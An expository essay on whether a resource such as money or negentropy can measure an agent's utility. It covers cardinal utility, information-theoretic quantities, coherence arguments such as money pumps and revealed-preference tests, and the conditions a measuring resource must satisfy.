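# Measuring utility with a universal resource: the necessary conditions, and whether negentropy meets them

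## What would it mean to measure utility?

A measuring stick of utility is a resource whose amounts, given up or accepted in exchange, show how much an agent values other things. Money is the familiar example. The most that a diner will pay to swap one pizza for another shows roughly how much more she likes the second. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, where an agent is anything that chooses, usually a person but also an animal, a firm or a machine. In May 2022 John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked what could serve as the measuring stick in a world where nothing is labelled "money". He had earlier suggested negentropy, a physical quantity, as a universally useful resource. Negentropy is measured in bits and utility is not, so whether negentropy can measure utility depends first on what kind of number each is.

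### Rankings and gaps

Decision theory starts from an agent's comparisons between options. These comparisons produce a ranking, called the agent's preference ordering, only if they meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states as axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam. An agent that violates transitivity may pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the option it started with, a problem known as the money pump. Completeness is open to doubt because few people could say how two more adults learning to read compares with two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires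 them to.

When both conditions hold over a finite set of options, the agent has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. For a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, the numbers from Amsterdam up to Cardiff could be 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 100. This is ordinal utility. It represents only the ranking, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well.

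Early in the twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that there was nothing more to be had. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reconstructs their reasoning: choices are the only secure evidence, and a choice of tea over coffee shows that tea ranks higher, never that it is worth twice as much. The trouble comes with uncertainty. An agent that does not know where its act will lead has to weigh good outcomes against bad ones, and the standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility,

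$$EU(X) = \sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o),$$

where $P_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $X$. An average of this kind depends on the gaps between the numbers, and ordinal numbers have no settled gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows the damage with a walker who wonders whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6.

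| | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0 | 2 |
| Dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 8 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 4.4 |

Both assignments rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the walker should take the umbrella under the first and leave it at home under the second, because the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes differ. In the first column, the gap between having free hands and carrying the umbrella equals the gap between carrying it and getting wet. In the second column, the first of these gaps is twice the second. Expected utility therefore needs cardinal utility, which gives the relative sizes of the gaps as well as the order.

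In 1926, Frank Ramsey found a way to measure the gaps between utilities from a person's choices, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. Their method uses lotteries. Suppose the traveller can have either Bangkok for certain or a ticket that yields Cardiff with probability $p$ and Amsterdam otherwise, and we raise $p$ until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at $p = 3/4$, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If we set $u(A) = 0$ and $u(C) = 1$, the ticket's expected utility, and hence Bangkok's utility, is $\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34$.

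The 0 and the 1 were free choices. Somebody else could put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and the same indifference would then put Bangkok at 4. This other function is $u' = 4u + 1$, an example of a positive affine transformation: multiply every utility by some $a$ above zero and add some $b$. No choice the traveller ever makes could favour one function over the other. Probabilities sum to 1, so for any lottery $L$

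$$EU'(L) = \sum_o P_L(o)\,\bigl(a\,u(o) + b\bigr) = a\,EU(L) + b,$$

and the new expected utilities stand in the same order as the old. What the two functions share, apart from the order, is the ratio between differences:

$$\frac{u(C)-u(B)}{u(B)-u(A)} = \frac{1 - 3/4}{3/4 - 0} = \frac13 = \frac{5-4}{4-1}.$$

Subtracting one utility from another removes $b$, and dividing one difference by another removes $a$. A ratio of plain utilities, however, can change with the scale. Cardiff's utility is 4/3 of Bangkok's on one scale and 5/4 of it on the other, so it is meaningless to say that Cardiff is "a third better" than Bangkok.

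Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved when the method works. Besides being complete and transitive, the agent's preferences over lotteries must be continuous and independent. Continuity means that long enough odds can offset any prize, however good or bad. Independence means that mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, at the same probability, does not reverse the agent's preference between them. If a lottery's prizes are themselves lotteries, the agent must care only about the final odds. Any agent that meets these conditions maximises the expected value of a utility function, which is unique except for its unit and its zero.

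Temperature scales leave the same two choices open, where to put zero and how large to make the unit. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. But the step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20 on both scales. Measurement theorists call this kind of scale an interval scale. Length is measured on a ratio scale, where only the unit is a matter of convention, so an arm that is four times as long as a pencil in inches is also four times as long in centimetres.

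*Pinpointing Utility* therefore recommends stating every utility as a ratio of two differences. Choose a baseline, say a normal day, and a unit, say the improvement that a tasty sandwich makes to it. A day as a whale, the essay's example, might then come out as 500 sandwiches better than a normal day. This means only that the agent is indifferent between the sandwich for certain and a 1-in-500 chance of the whale day. Suppose she is also indifferent between the sandwich and a 30 per cent chance of sun in place of the usual rain. If she is consistent, she must then value certain sun exactly as much as a 1-in-150 chance of the whale day. A cardinal utility function is useful because it lets us predict choices like this one without having to offer them to her.

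A sandwich can serve as a unit of utility here and still be a poor way to measure it. The unit is the difference in utility between a normal day with a sandwich and the same day without one. The axioms don't require a second sandwich to be worth as much as the first, or a sandwich in the sun to be worth as much as one in the rain. Money has the same weakness, since twice as much money need not bring twice as much utility. In Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 or nothing, but a pauper may not. The odds and prizes are the same for both, so the ducats must be worth different amounts to them.

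### Counting in bits

Negentropy belongs to a different family of numbers, which are calculated from probabilities and don't require preferences. Suppose a marble is in one of 16 slots, each equally likely. Each yes-or-no question can halve the remaining slots, so four questions are enough to find the marble, and specifying its location takes 4 bits. If the marble is confined to 4 of the slots, again equally likely, two questions are enough, so the confinement has removed 2 bits of uncertainty.

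Entropy extends this count to unequal probabilities. If slot $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i},$$

the average number of bits needed to say which slot holds the marble. With 16 equal probabilities it gives $\log_2 16 = 4$. For a marble that lies in one of four slots with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it gives 1.75 bits, a little under the 2 bits of four equal slots, because an efficient code saves its shortest name for the likeliest slot: one bit for the first, two for the next and three for each of the others. (When the probabilities are not powers of one half, code names of whole bits reach the entropy only approximately, by naming the positions of many marbles at once.)

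KL divergence, which takes its initials from Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, is the cost of using a code made for the wrong distribution. A code designed for the distribution $q$ spends $\log_2(1/q_i)$ bits on slot $i$. If the marble in fact follows $p$, the average excess over the best code is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i} - \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i} = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

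Someone who knows only that there are 16 slots will use 4-bit names. If the marble is only ever in four of them, 2-bit names would be enough, so the excess is 2 bits. The order of $p$ and $q$ matters. If a code has names for only those four slots but the marble moves among all 16, the divergence is infinite, because the code has no names for the other twelve.

The negentropy of a system is the amount by which its entropy falls short of the maximum possible under its constraints, $J(p) = H_{\max} - H(p)$. For the marble in its 16 slots the maximum is 4 bits, so a marble confined to four of them has a negentropy of $4 - 2 = 2$ bits. That this equals the KL divergence just found is no coincidence. Take $n$ equally available states and let $q$ be the uniform distribution, $q_i = 1/n$. Then

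$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 (n\,p_i) = \log_2 n - H(p) = J(p),$$

because $\log_2 n$ is the largest entropy that $n$ states can have. The condition that the states be equally available is doing real work here. If the slots lie at different heights and something holds the marble's average energy at a given value, the distribution with the largest entropy will generally not be uniform, and the divergence from the uniform one will overstate the negentropy.

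Negentropy has a natural zero, at maximum entropy, and only its unit is conventional, since changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every value by the same factor. It therefore has a ratio scale, like length but unlike utility. It also doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The negentropy is 2 bits whether the marble is confined to slots 1 to 4 or to slots 13 to 16. But for an agent that gives slot 16 a utility of 1 and every other slot 0, the first confinement has an expected utility of 0 and the second 1/4, compared with 1/16 when the marble is free to lie anywhere. So negentropy cannot be the same thing as utility, though it might still be something like money, which an agent can spend on whatever it prefers.

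### Wentworth's question

Lotteries with stated odds work well for travellers, but less well for the systems that interested Wentworth, who signs his essays johnswentworth. *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021), published the year before he posed his question, proposed a search for theorems about the kinds of agent that natural selection, the training of machine-learning systems or economic competition will tend to favour. Existing examples included the coherence theorems, which say, roughly, that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will give up resources for nothing. He thought these theorems fell short, partly because they let the agent interact with its environment only through bets specified in advance. In the discussion of that essay, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked that coherence arguments need some further assumption, such as the existence of a money-like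 resource that the agent does not want for its own sake.

In a reply to a reader's comment on *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, johnswentworth (2021) asked in what sense the bacterium *E. coli* approximates an expected-utility maximiser and a rock does not. Some choices of utility function make the claim trivial, and he wanted it to have implications that could be wrong. Lotteries did not help, because their probabilities have to come from outside the theorem. He offered financial markets as a better model. An observer can use the prices of options on a stock to work out the probabilities that the market implies for the stock's future price, and many coherence theorems work in much the same way, using the trade-offs an agent accepts in place of prices. But a price is an amount of something, and a bacterium has no money. The 2022 question probably grew out of this gap, though Wentworth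 did not describe its history that way.

In his essay series *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*, johnswentworth posed this question directly after two essays on optimisation, the steering of some part of the world into a small set of states. He began with money and named two properties that let it measure utility. First, more money is better, all else equal, so an agent has reason to take the cheaper of two routes to the same result. Second, amounts of money add, so a dollar spent on one exchange and a dollar spent on another make two dollars spent. A wooden ruler has counterparts of both properties, since a larger reading means a greater distance and distances along a straight line add.

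Wentworth then asked what program could pick out all the resources in a simulation of a world with strange physics, where nothing is labelled as a resource. He also asked what this notion of a resource would imply about the utility functions that those resources measure. He wanted an answer derived from physics, without assuming an agent at the start, because it could then help show which physical systems contain agents.

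This request involves two problems. The first is to determine how a quantity must relate to an agent's preferences to serve as a measuring stick, which can be studied mathematically without reference to a particular world. The second is how an observer who sees only matter in motion could find such a quantity. Solving one problem might not solve the other. For example, it would be easy to write a program that looks for quantities whose amounts add, but in a world like this one it would soon find electric charge, which hardly any agent has a reason to hoard. The program must be given the conditions before it can search. But one of those conditions, that more is better, refers to what some agent prefers, and the program has to start without information about where the agents are.

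## Why do coherence arguments need a resource?

The simplest coherence argument is the money pump. Suppose a diner will pay a dollar to swap her pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, another dollar to swap mushroom for anchovy, and a third to swap anchovy for pepperoni. After three trades she has the pizza she started with and $3 less. Wentworth used this example to explain why coherence arguments need a resource that works like money.

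### What the lost $3 prove

If the diner starts with $3, her trades take her through four situations:

(pepperoni, $3) → (mushroom, $2) → (anchovy, $1) → (pepperoni, $0).

Suppose she prefers each situation to the one before it, and her preferences are transitive. Then she prefers pepperoni with no money to pepperoni with $3. If more money is better for her, given the same topping, no utility function over toppings can account for her trades. If less money is better, her trades may be sensible, since somebody who wanted to get rid of her cash could make all three. We can't tell which of these is true just from the $3 she spent.

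The diner could still have a utility function over something else. Perhaps she enjoys changing her mind, and gives the highest utility to evenings on which she pays for three changes of topping. Any system can be described as a utility maximiser in this way, by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. Even a rock would qualify. Critics often conclude that coherence arguments are trivial, because they would exclude nothing.

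According to Wentworth, coherence arguments need a resource because it makes them non-trivial. An observer who declares in advance that utility depends on toppings, and that spending more of the resource to get the same topping is a loss, can find behaviour that doesn't fit. But a system that wastes nothing need not be an agent, since even a rock passes this test by never spending anything.

Wentworth thought this kind of waste matters because so many goals require money or energy. He expected a system that throws them away to steer the world less well, but admitted that this argument was intuitive rather than mathematical.

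### Dollars per life

The diner presumably likes having money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, described an agent who doesn't care about it at all. In his *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. His options include these:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
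|---|---|---|---|
| A liver transplant for a five-year-old | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,300 |
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |

Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the other two. He has paid $1 million to save one life while refusing to save others at $100 each. If he cancelled the transplant, he could buy both the machine and the training for $110,000, save 103 lives instead of one, and have $890,000 left. In general, if no single price per life fits all his decisions, he could save more lives by spending the same money differently. So if he is already saving as many lives as he can, he must act as though a life had a single price, say $500,000, taking the options that cost less per life and refusing those that cost more.

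Robert need not have any such number in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and refuses everything above $600,000, with no options in between, a price of $510,000 fits his choices as well as one of $590,000. The single price also holds only for options that are small compared with the budget. With $4 million left, he cannot take an option that saves 15 lives for $5 million, even though it costs only about $333,000 per life, and he may do best to save 8 lives for $4 million instead.

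We can measure Robert's choices in money, even if he doesn't want money itself, because each dollar could have saved lives elsewhere and any dollar would do that equally well. But this works only if he has a single aim. If he also thinks that a child's life is worth several old people's lives, we can no longer judge how well he has done by the number of lives saved.

Yudkowsky gives an example that uses fruit instead of money. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most 2. The fruit can play the role of money here because Alice would rather have more of each kind, and we can add up what she gave and what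 she got.

### Waste as a share of the budget

Economists have an exact version of this argument for shoppers. Suppose that on occasion $t$ a shopper faces prices $p^t$ and buys the bundle of goods $x^t$. The bundle's cost, $p^t\cdot x^t$, is the sum of each price times the quantity bought. If some other bundle $x^s$ would have cost no more, so that

$$p^t\cdot x^s \le p^t\cdot x^t,$$

the purchase reveals that $x^t$ is at least as good as $x^s$ for this shopper. If $x^s$ would have cost strictly less, $x^t$ must be strictly better, because the shopper could have bought $x^s$ and spent the difference on more goods.

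In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function that rises with the quantity of every good if and only if no chain of these comparisons leads from a bundle back to itself with a strict step on the way. A function fits the list if each purchase had the highest utility of any bundle the shopper could afford. The requirement that utility rises with quantity matters because, without it, a function that gives every bundle the same utility would fit any list of purchases, just as a suitable function fits the rock.

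Real shoppers make mistakes, so Afriat also proposed a measure, now known as the critical cost efficiency index, of how far a list of purchases is from being consistent.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 0) | 8 | 4 |
| (1, 2) | (0, 4) | 8 | 4 |

The first purchase reveals that four units of the first good are strictly better than four of the second, and the second purchase reveals the opposite. No utility function that rises with quantity can fit both. Now shrink the budgets. Count a comparison only if the rejected bundle would have cost no more than a share $e$ of what the shopper spent:

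$$p^t\cdot x^s \le e\,(p^t\cdot x^t).$$

The index is the upper limit of the values of $e$ that leave no contradiction. Here the strict comparisons disappear when $8e$ falls to 4, so the index is 0.5. The shopper paid 16 in all for four units of each good but could have bought the same goods for 8 by making each purchase on the other occasion, and so wasted half the money.

The share wasted is sometimes harder to work out. If the rejected bundle had cost half as much on the first occasion but 95 per cent as much on the second, the index would be 0.95, because dropping one of the two comparisons is enough to break the circle. The index therefore gives the smallest uniform cut in budgets that would make the shopper's choices consistent.

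Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman used the index in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch population. Each participant made 25 choices, each time dividing a budget between two accounts at given prices, knowing that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to do so. The mean index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average before a participant's choices fitted a utility function. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth.

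The index measures how much money a person's inconsistency could cost, not how much utility the person gets, so someone can score highly while choosing badly. A participant who always put the whole budget into the first account would score a perfect 1, even when the other account was cheaper and offered a larger prize at the same odds.

### Coherence without a resource

One reader of Wentworth's essay doubted that money added anything to the argument. If the diner prefers mushroom to pepperoni, anchovy to mushroom and pepperoni to anchovy, her preferences are circular whether or not she pays. On this view, that already makes her irrational, because transitivity is an axiom of rational choice.

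Three preferences are enough to make a circle, but an observer sees trades and has to infer the preferences from them. A diner who changes toppings for free three times in a row may not mind which pizza she has. Indifference is a less likely explanation if she pays each time. The payment also gives us a reason to think the circle is a fault. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts from the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes, and asks what could be wrong with circular ones besides their failure to fit somebody's mathematics. Yudkowsky's answer was that they lead the diner to pay a penny for the slice she already had. The loss need not be money. In an example he borrowed from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, somebody with circular preferences between San Francisco, Berkeley and San Jose wastes time on taxi rides.

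Wentworth later found a way to do without the resource. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers an agent in a world that passes through a series of states. At each step the agent sees the whole state and picks an action, and the two together determine the next state. Only the final state has any value. In this setup, some policies (rules for picking actions) cannot be optimal unless every final state is equally valuable, in which case it makes no difference what the agent does.

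Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other in one step but, like a rock, always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, state X must be at least as good as state Y, because the agent stays in X when it could go to Y. But it would also stay in Y when it could go to X, so Y must be at least as good as X. The policy is therefore optimal only if all states are equally good.

The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state $S$ at time $t$ is the value of the best state that the agent can reach from it in the next step:

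$$V(S,t) = \max_{S'} V(S',t+1).$$

Suppose an agent can move to either A or B from each of two states, and it moves to A from one and to B from the other. Both moves can be optimal only if A and B have the same value at that time, so the final states the policy reaches from A and from B must also have the same value. If such equalities link all the final states, the policy can be optimal only when every final state has the same value, and the theorem also establishes the converse.

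Nobody in this world offers the agent a trade. In the discussion that followed, the critic keith_wynroe, in *All of keith_wynroe's Comments + Replies*, suggested that the theorem must still assume some interesting set of resources, since otherwise one could redescribe any short-sighted agent as a far-sighted one. johnswentworth replied that the theorem needs only space and time, so that some things can be far away from the agent's decision, and no notion of resources. He added that he had moved away from his older framing in terms of resources over the previous year or so.

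He had replaced one restriction on the utility function with another. The diner's utility could not depend on the history of her trades, and this agent's utility cannot depend on anything before the final state. As *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* points out, without this restriction every policy is optimal for some set of rewards, because we can reward the agent at each step for whatever it does. A reader gave an example with two doors that both lead to two prize rooms. An agent goes to room A after entering by the front door and room B after entering by the side door. If only the rooms matter, this policy is optimal only if they are equally good. But if the final state includes a record of the door, there are four final states instead of two, and a bonus for walking straight ahead makes the policy optimal.

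Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, stated the gap in general terms in the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. If the agent always starts from the same state and no two paths lead to the same state, then every path is the best way to reach its final state, because it is the only way. Wentworth agreed that this was technically correct. The case has some basis in physics, since under the basic laws the past always leaves some trace. A preference never to use one's little finger could in principle be restated as an extremely complicated preference about the positions and speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. Byrnes thought this hardly mattered, since different pasts lead to the same result as far as anyone can measure. His reply is persuasive, but it means that the theorem depends on how finely we describe the states.

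In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found the same difficulty in the standard arguments. A money pump needs the same outcome to turn up at several points in a series of choices. If an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, and the agent cares how it got there, no outcome can turn up twice. Schwarz proposed avoiding this by considering an agent that wants only more wealth, and so doesn't care how it got there. If such an agent should maximise expected utility, any rule that is correct for all agents must agree with expected utility in this case, and expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that does. He offered this as an argument to the best explanation, with details still to fill in.

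The toy theorem also gives only an ordinal utility function, whereas a measuring stick would give more. Its proof constructs values that fit a consistent policy by sorting the final states and numbering them. An agent can therefore be coherent in a world without resources or lotteries, but we can't infer from its choices there how much better one outcome is than another.

### Options that nothing will tip

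None of these arguments addresses completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that coherence arguments have never justified it. He also argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies, and the complete class theorem, a result from statistics that does, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

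Thornley's example of an incomplete preference is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, as you would be between two equal piles of banknotes, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. But you may well still prefer neither after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

Agents with gaps seem open to a money pump. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B. It first chooses whether to take A or go on, and if it goes on, it chooses between B and A−. Its preferences allow it to go on and then take A−, though it could have had A. Thornley replied that its preferences don't require this, and that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already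 turned down. After passing up A, it will then refuse A− and take B. He argued that this policy protects the agent from every money pump of this kind. The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from the last one.

Yudkowsky was unconvinced and wrote that whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. He argued that if money pumps can force completeness and transitivity in this way, the complete class theorem provides the rest of the argument, so at least one coherence theorem exists. Thornley answered that under his own policy the agent does have a reason to object, because it turned down something better earlier.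 The proof of the complete class theorem also requires completeness, because it needs a real number for the value of each result. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of an agent that is incoherent but not dominated. Another reader suggested an agent that follows Thornley's policy and prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if the first has at least as many of both fruits and more of at least one.

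Thornley seems to be right on the narrow point, since the swaps Yudkowsky described fail against an agent that remembers what it has refused. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. One participant said that an agent with a single gap would behave almost exactly like an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that an agent can have many gaps and may then behave quite differently.

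A gap is a problem for measurement even if the agent never wastes money. Suppose that adding $300 to the egg would be just enough to make you prefer it to the album, and adding $800 to the album would be just enough to make you prefer the album. If you were indifferent at some exact price, your choices would fix the difference in value between the two. With a gap, they show only that the album is worth somewhere between $800 less than the egg and $300 more. Offering other amounts cannot narrow that range, because within it you have no preference to measure.

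## What must a resource be like to measure one agent's utility?

Consider a diner with no preferential gaps, since no choice of resource can remove them. She has one of several pizzas and some money, and an observer wants to work out the utilities of the pizzas from the trades she will accept. Wentworth required that more money be better for her and that amounts of money add. His readers proposed further conditions, and others come from measurement theory, the mathematical study of when numbers can represent relations between objects.

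The conditions the money must meet depend on how much the observer wants to learn. He may want only a ranking of the pizzas, or a cardinal scale, or prices he can read directly as differences in utility. In the table, marginal value means the value of one more unit.

| Condition on the resource | For a ranking | For a cardinal scale | For prices that equal utility differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of it is better | Needed | Needed | Needed |
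| Its value does not depend on the thing it measures (separability) | Needed in a weak form | Needed | Needed |
| The agent can exchange it for everything measured, in fine enough amounts | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Its amounts add | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Its marginal value is constant | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

### Ranking by payment

The observer can test whether the diner prefers mushroom to pepperoni by offering her the swap for a cent. If she accepts, she prefers mushroom, provided that the cent was worth something to her. The resource must therefore be one that she always prefers more of, or always prefers less of, over the range of amounts in use. If she prefers less, she can show that she wants the swap by accepting more of the resource, such as somebody's rubbish, in exchange. This requirement applies only to what she holds herself, since money in a rival's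 hands may harm her. One of Wentworth's readers asked only that the agent never prefer less of the resource. That condition is too weak because it allows a resource she doesn't care about at all, and she might give up any amount of it for a swap that she doesn't care about either.

Separability matters even if we only want to rank options. Suppose an agent is choosing between a car and a bicycle, and the resource is petrol, which is always of some use to her because she also runs a generator. She prefers the car if she has a full tank's worth of petrol, and the bicycle if she has none. Petrol cannot rank the two vehicles, because their order depends on how much petrol she has. Weak separability rules this out because it requires that if she prefers one option to another at one level of the resource, she prefers it at every level.

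The resource must also come in small enough pieces. If the diner has only $20 notes, she will refuse to pay for a swap worth $3 to her, just as she would refuse to pay for one worth nothing. A ranking requires the smallest piece to be worth less than the smallest gap between two options. On a cardinal scale, coarse pieces only narrow a value to a range. If she would pay one note but not two, the swap is worth between $20 and $40 to her.

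The need for fine change differs in kind from the other conditions. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, separates coherence axioms from structure axioms. Coherence axioms, such as transitivity, follow from the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. Structure axioms do not follow from that claim, but the proofs need them. They require a rich enough set of options and a complete set of preferences over them, and fine change belongs in this group. If strength of preference is a real fact about the diner's mind, she may have exact utilities even though nobody can give her change for a twenty. If a utility function only redescribes her preferences, there is no exact utility gap to find until she has preferences about smaller sums.

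We can use a resource to rank an agent's preferences even if its amounts can't be added together. For example, an officer may want every promotion, even though two lieutenants' commissions don't add up to a captain's. If he gives up a rank for a posting by the sea, he still shows that he values the posting more than the rank.

No resource can measure an agent's utility if the agent's answers depend on how the observer asks. In *The Domain and Interpretation of Utility Functions*, Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove (2001) discuss people who choose cleaner air over a video recorder but name a lower price for the cleaner air. They compare such a person to a balance with arms of unequal length, which may tip towards the lighter of two objects. A weigher can still test whether two objects have the same mass by replacing one with the other on the same arm and checking whether the balance behaves as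 before. In their analogy, naming a price works like this substitution, and the bias arises when people compare two things directly. They present the idea as exploratory, and a conflict between prices and choices does not by itself show which of the two is biased.

### How lengths come to add

Numbers can represent length because joining rods end to end behaves like adding numbers. Early measurement theorists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts, turned this observation into axioms and proved theorems from them. Otto Hölder did so in 1901. In a common modern form, the conditions for rods are these:

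- Comparing the rods puts them in a consistent order from shortest to longest.
- When several rods are joined, it makes no difference which pair is joined first.
- Joining the same rod to each of two others does not change which is longer.
- Two rods joined together are longer than either alone.
- If one rod is longer than another, some further rod fits into the difference.
- Enough copies of any rod, however short, will together outreach any other.

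Given these conditions, we can assign each rod a number so that the number for two joined rods is the sum of their separate numbers, and we are free to choose only the unit. The proof works like measuring a long plank by laying copies of a short stick end to end along it. If seven copies fall short of the plank's end and eight reach past it, the plank is between seven and eight sticks long. A shorter stick narrows the range. Measurement theorists call the row of equal copies a standard sequence.

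Piles of small coins meet the same conditions, to a good approximation, so amounts of money have a ratio scale. But this is a scale for money, and the observer wants one for pizzas. There the pieces to lay end to end are the upgrades. An upgrade from pizza A to pizza B followed by one from B to C makes an upgrade from A to C, and the gaps in utility add in the same way:

$$u(C)-u(A) = [u(B)-u(A)] + [u(C)-u(B)].$$

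The observer still needs a way to tell whether two upgrades raise the diner's utility equally. He can't compare the upgrades directly, so he compares how much of the resource the diner will give up for each.

### When prices equal utility differences

The comparison is easiest if the diner's utility for having pizza $x$ and $m$ dollars is

$$u(x,m) = v(x) + m,$$

where $v(x)$ is the pizza's own contribution. Economists call this form quasilinear, because it is linear in money but $v$ can take any values. Her highest price $p$ for swapping $x$ for $y$ leaves her exactly as well off as before, so

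$$v(y) + m - p = v(x) + m, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad p = v(y) - v(x).$$

The price of each swap equals the difference in utility, whatever her wealth $m$. If a dollar adds $\lambda$ to her utility instead of 1, the price becomes $(v(y)-v(x))/\lambda$, which changes only the unit.

The converse also holds. Suppose that she prefers more money to less and that her price for any given swap doesn't depend on how much money she has. Fix a pizza A and let $v(x)$ be her price for swapping A for $x$, which is negative if she would have to be paid to swap. Then she is indifferent between having $x$ with $m$ dollars and having A with $m + v(x)$ dollars. Since she prefers more money, she ranks all combinations of pizza and money by $v(x)+m$. The observer can test whether her price depends on how much money she has by asking her price for a swap, giving her a large sum, and asking again.

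Most people who aren't poor would probably come close to passing for a pizza, because its price hardly changes what their next dollar is worth to them. The assumption is much less safe for larger sums because, as in Bernoulli's example, what money is worth to people depends on how rich they are.

### Equal upgrades at unequal prices

Now suppose that money has diminishing marginal value for the diner, and that her utility is

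$$u(x,m) = v(x) + \ln m, \qquad v(A)=0,\quad v(B)=\ln 2,\quad v(C)=\ln 4.$$

The upgrades from A to B and from B to C are equal, since each adds $\ln 2$. She starts with pizza A and $100. For B she will pay at most the $p$ that satisfies

$$\ln 2 + \ln(100-p) = \ln 100,$$

which gives $100 - p = 50$, so she pays $50. She now has B and $50. For C she will pay at most the $q$ that satisfies $\ln 4 + \ln(50-q) = \ln 2 + \ln 50$, so $50 - q = 25$ and she pays $25. If she had gone directly from A to C, the equation $\ln 4 + \ln(100-r) = \ln 100$ would have given a price of $75.

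The payments of $50 and $25 add up to the direct price of $75, and more money is always better for her, so her dollars have both of the properties that Wentworth named. But she pays twice as much for the first upgrade as for the second, even though both add the same utility. Somebody who used her payments to measure differences in utility would rank the pizzas correctly but get the sizes of the gaps between them wrong.

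The sum matches the direct price because she is indifferent between A with $100, B with $50 and C with $25. For any agent who has transitive preferences and prefers more money to less, a chain of payments will add up to the direct price. So we can't infer from this match whether money measures her utility in equal steps.

We can get equal prices for equal upgrades by pricing each one from the same starting wealth. If she starts with B and $100, her price for C is now $50, the same as her price for B when she had A and $100. But the two prices then add up to $100 instead of $75. This is a little like electrical resistance, which adds when two resistors are connected one after the other but not when they are connected side by side.

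Her buying and selling prices also differ. If she has A and $100, she would pay at most $50 to switch to B. If she has B and $100, she would want at least $100 to switch back to A, because $\ln 200 = \ln 2 + \ln 100$. For a diner with quasilinear utility, the two prices would be equal.

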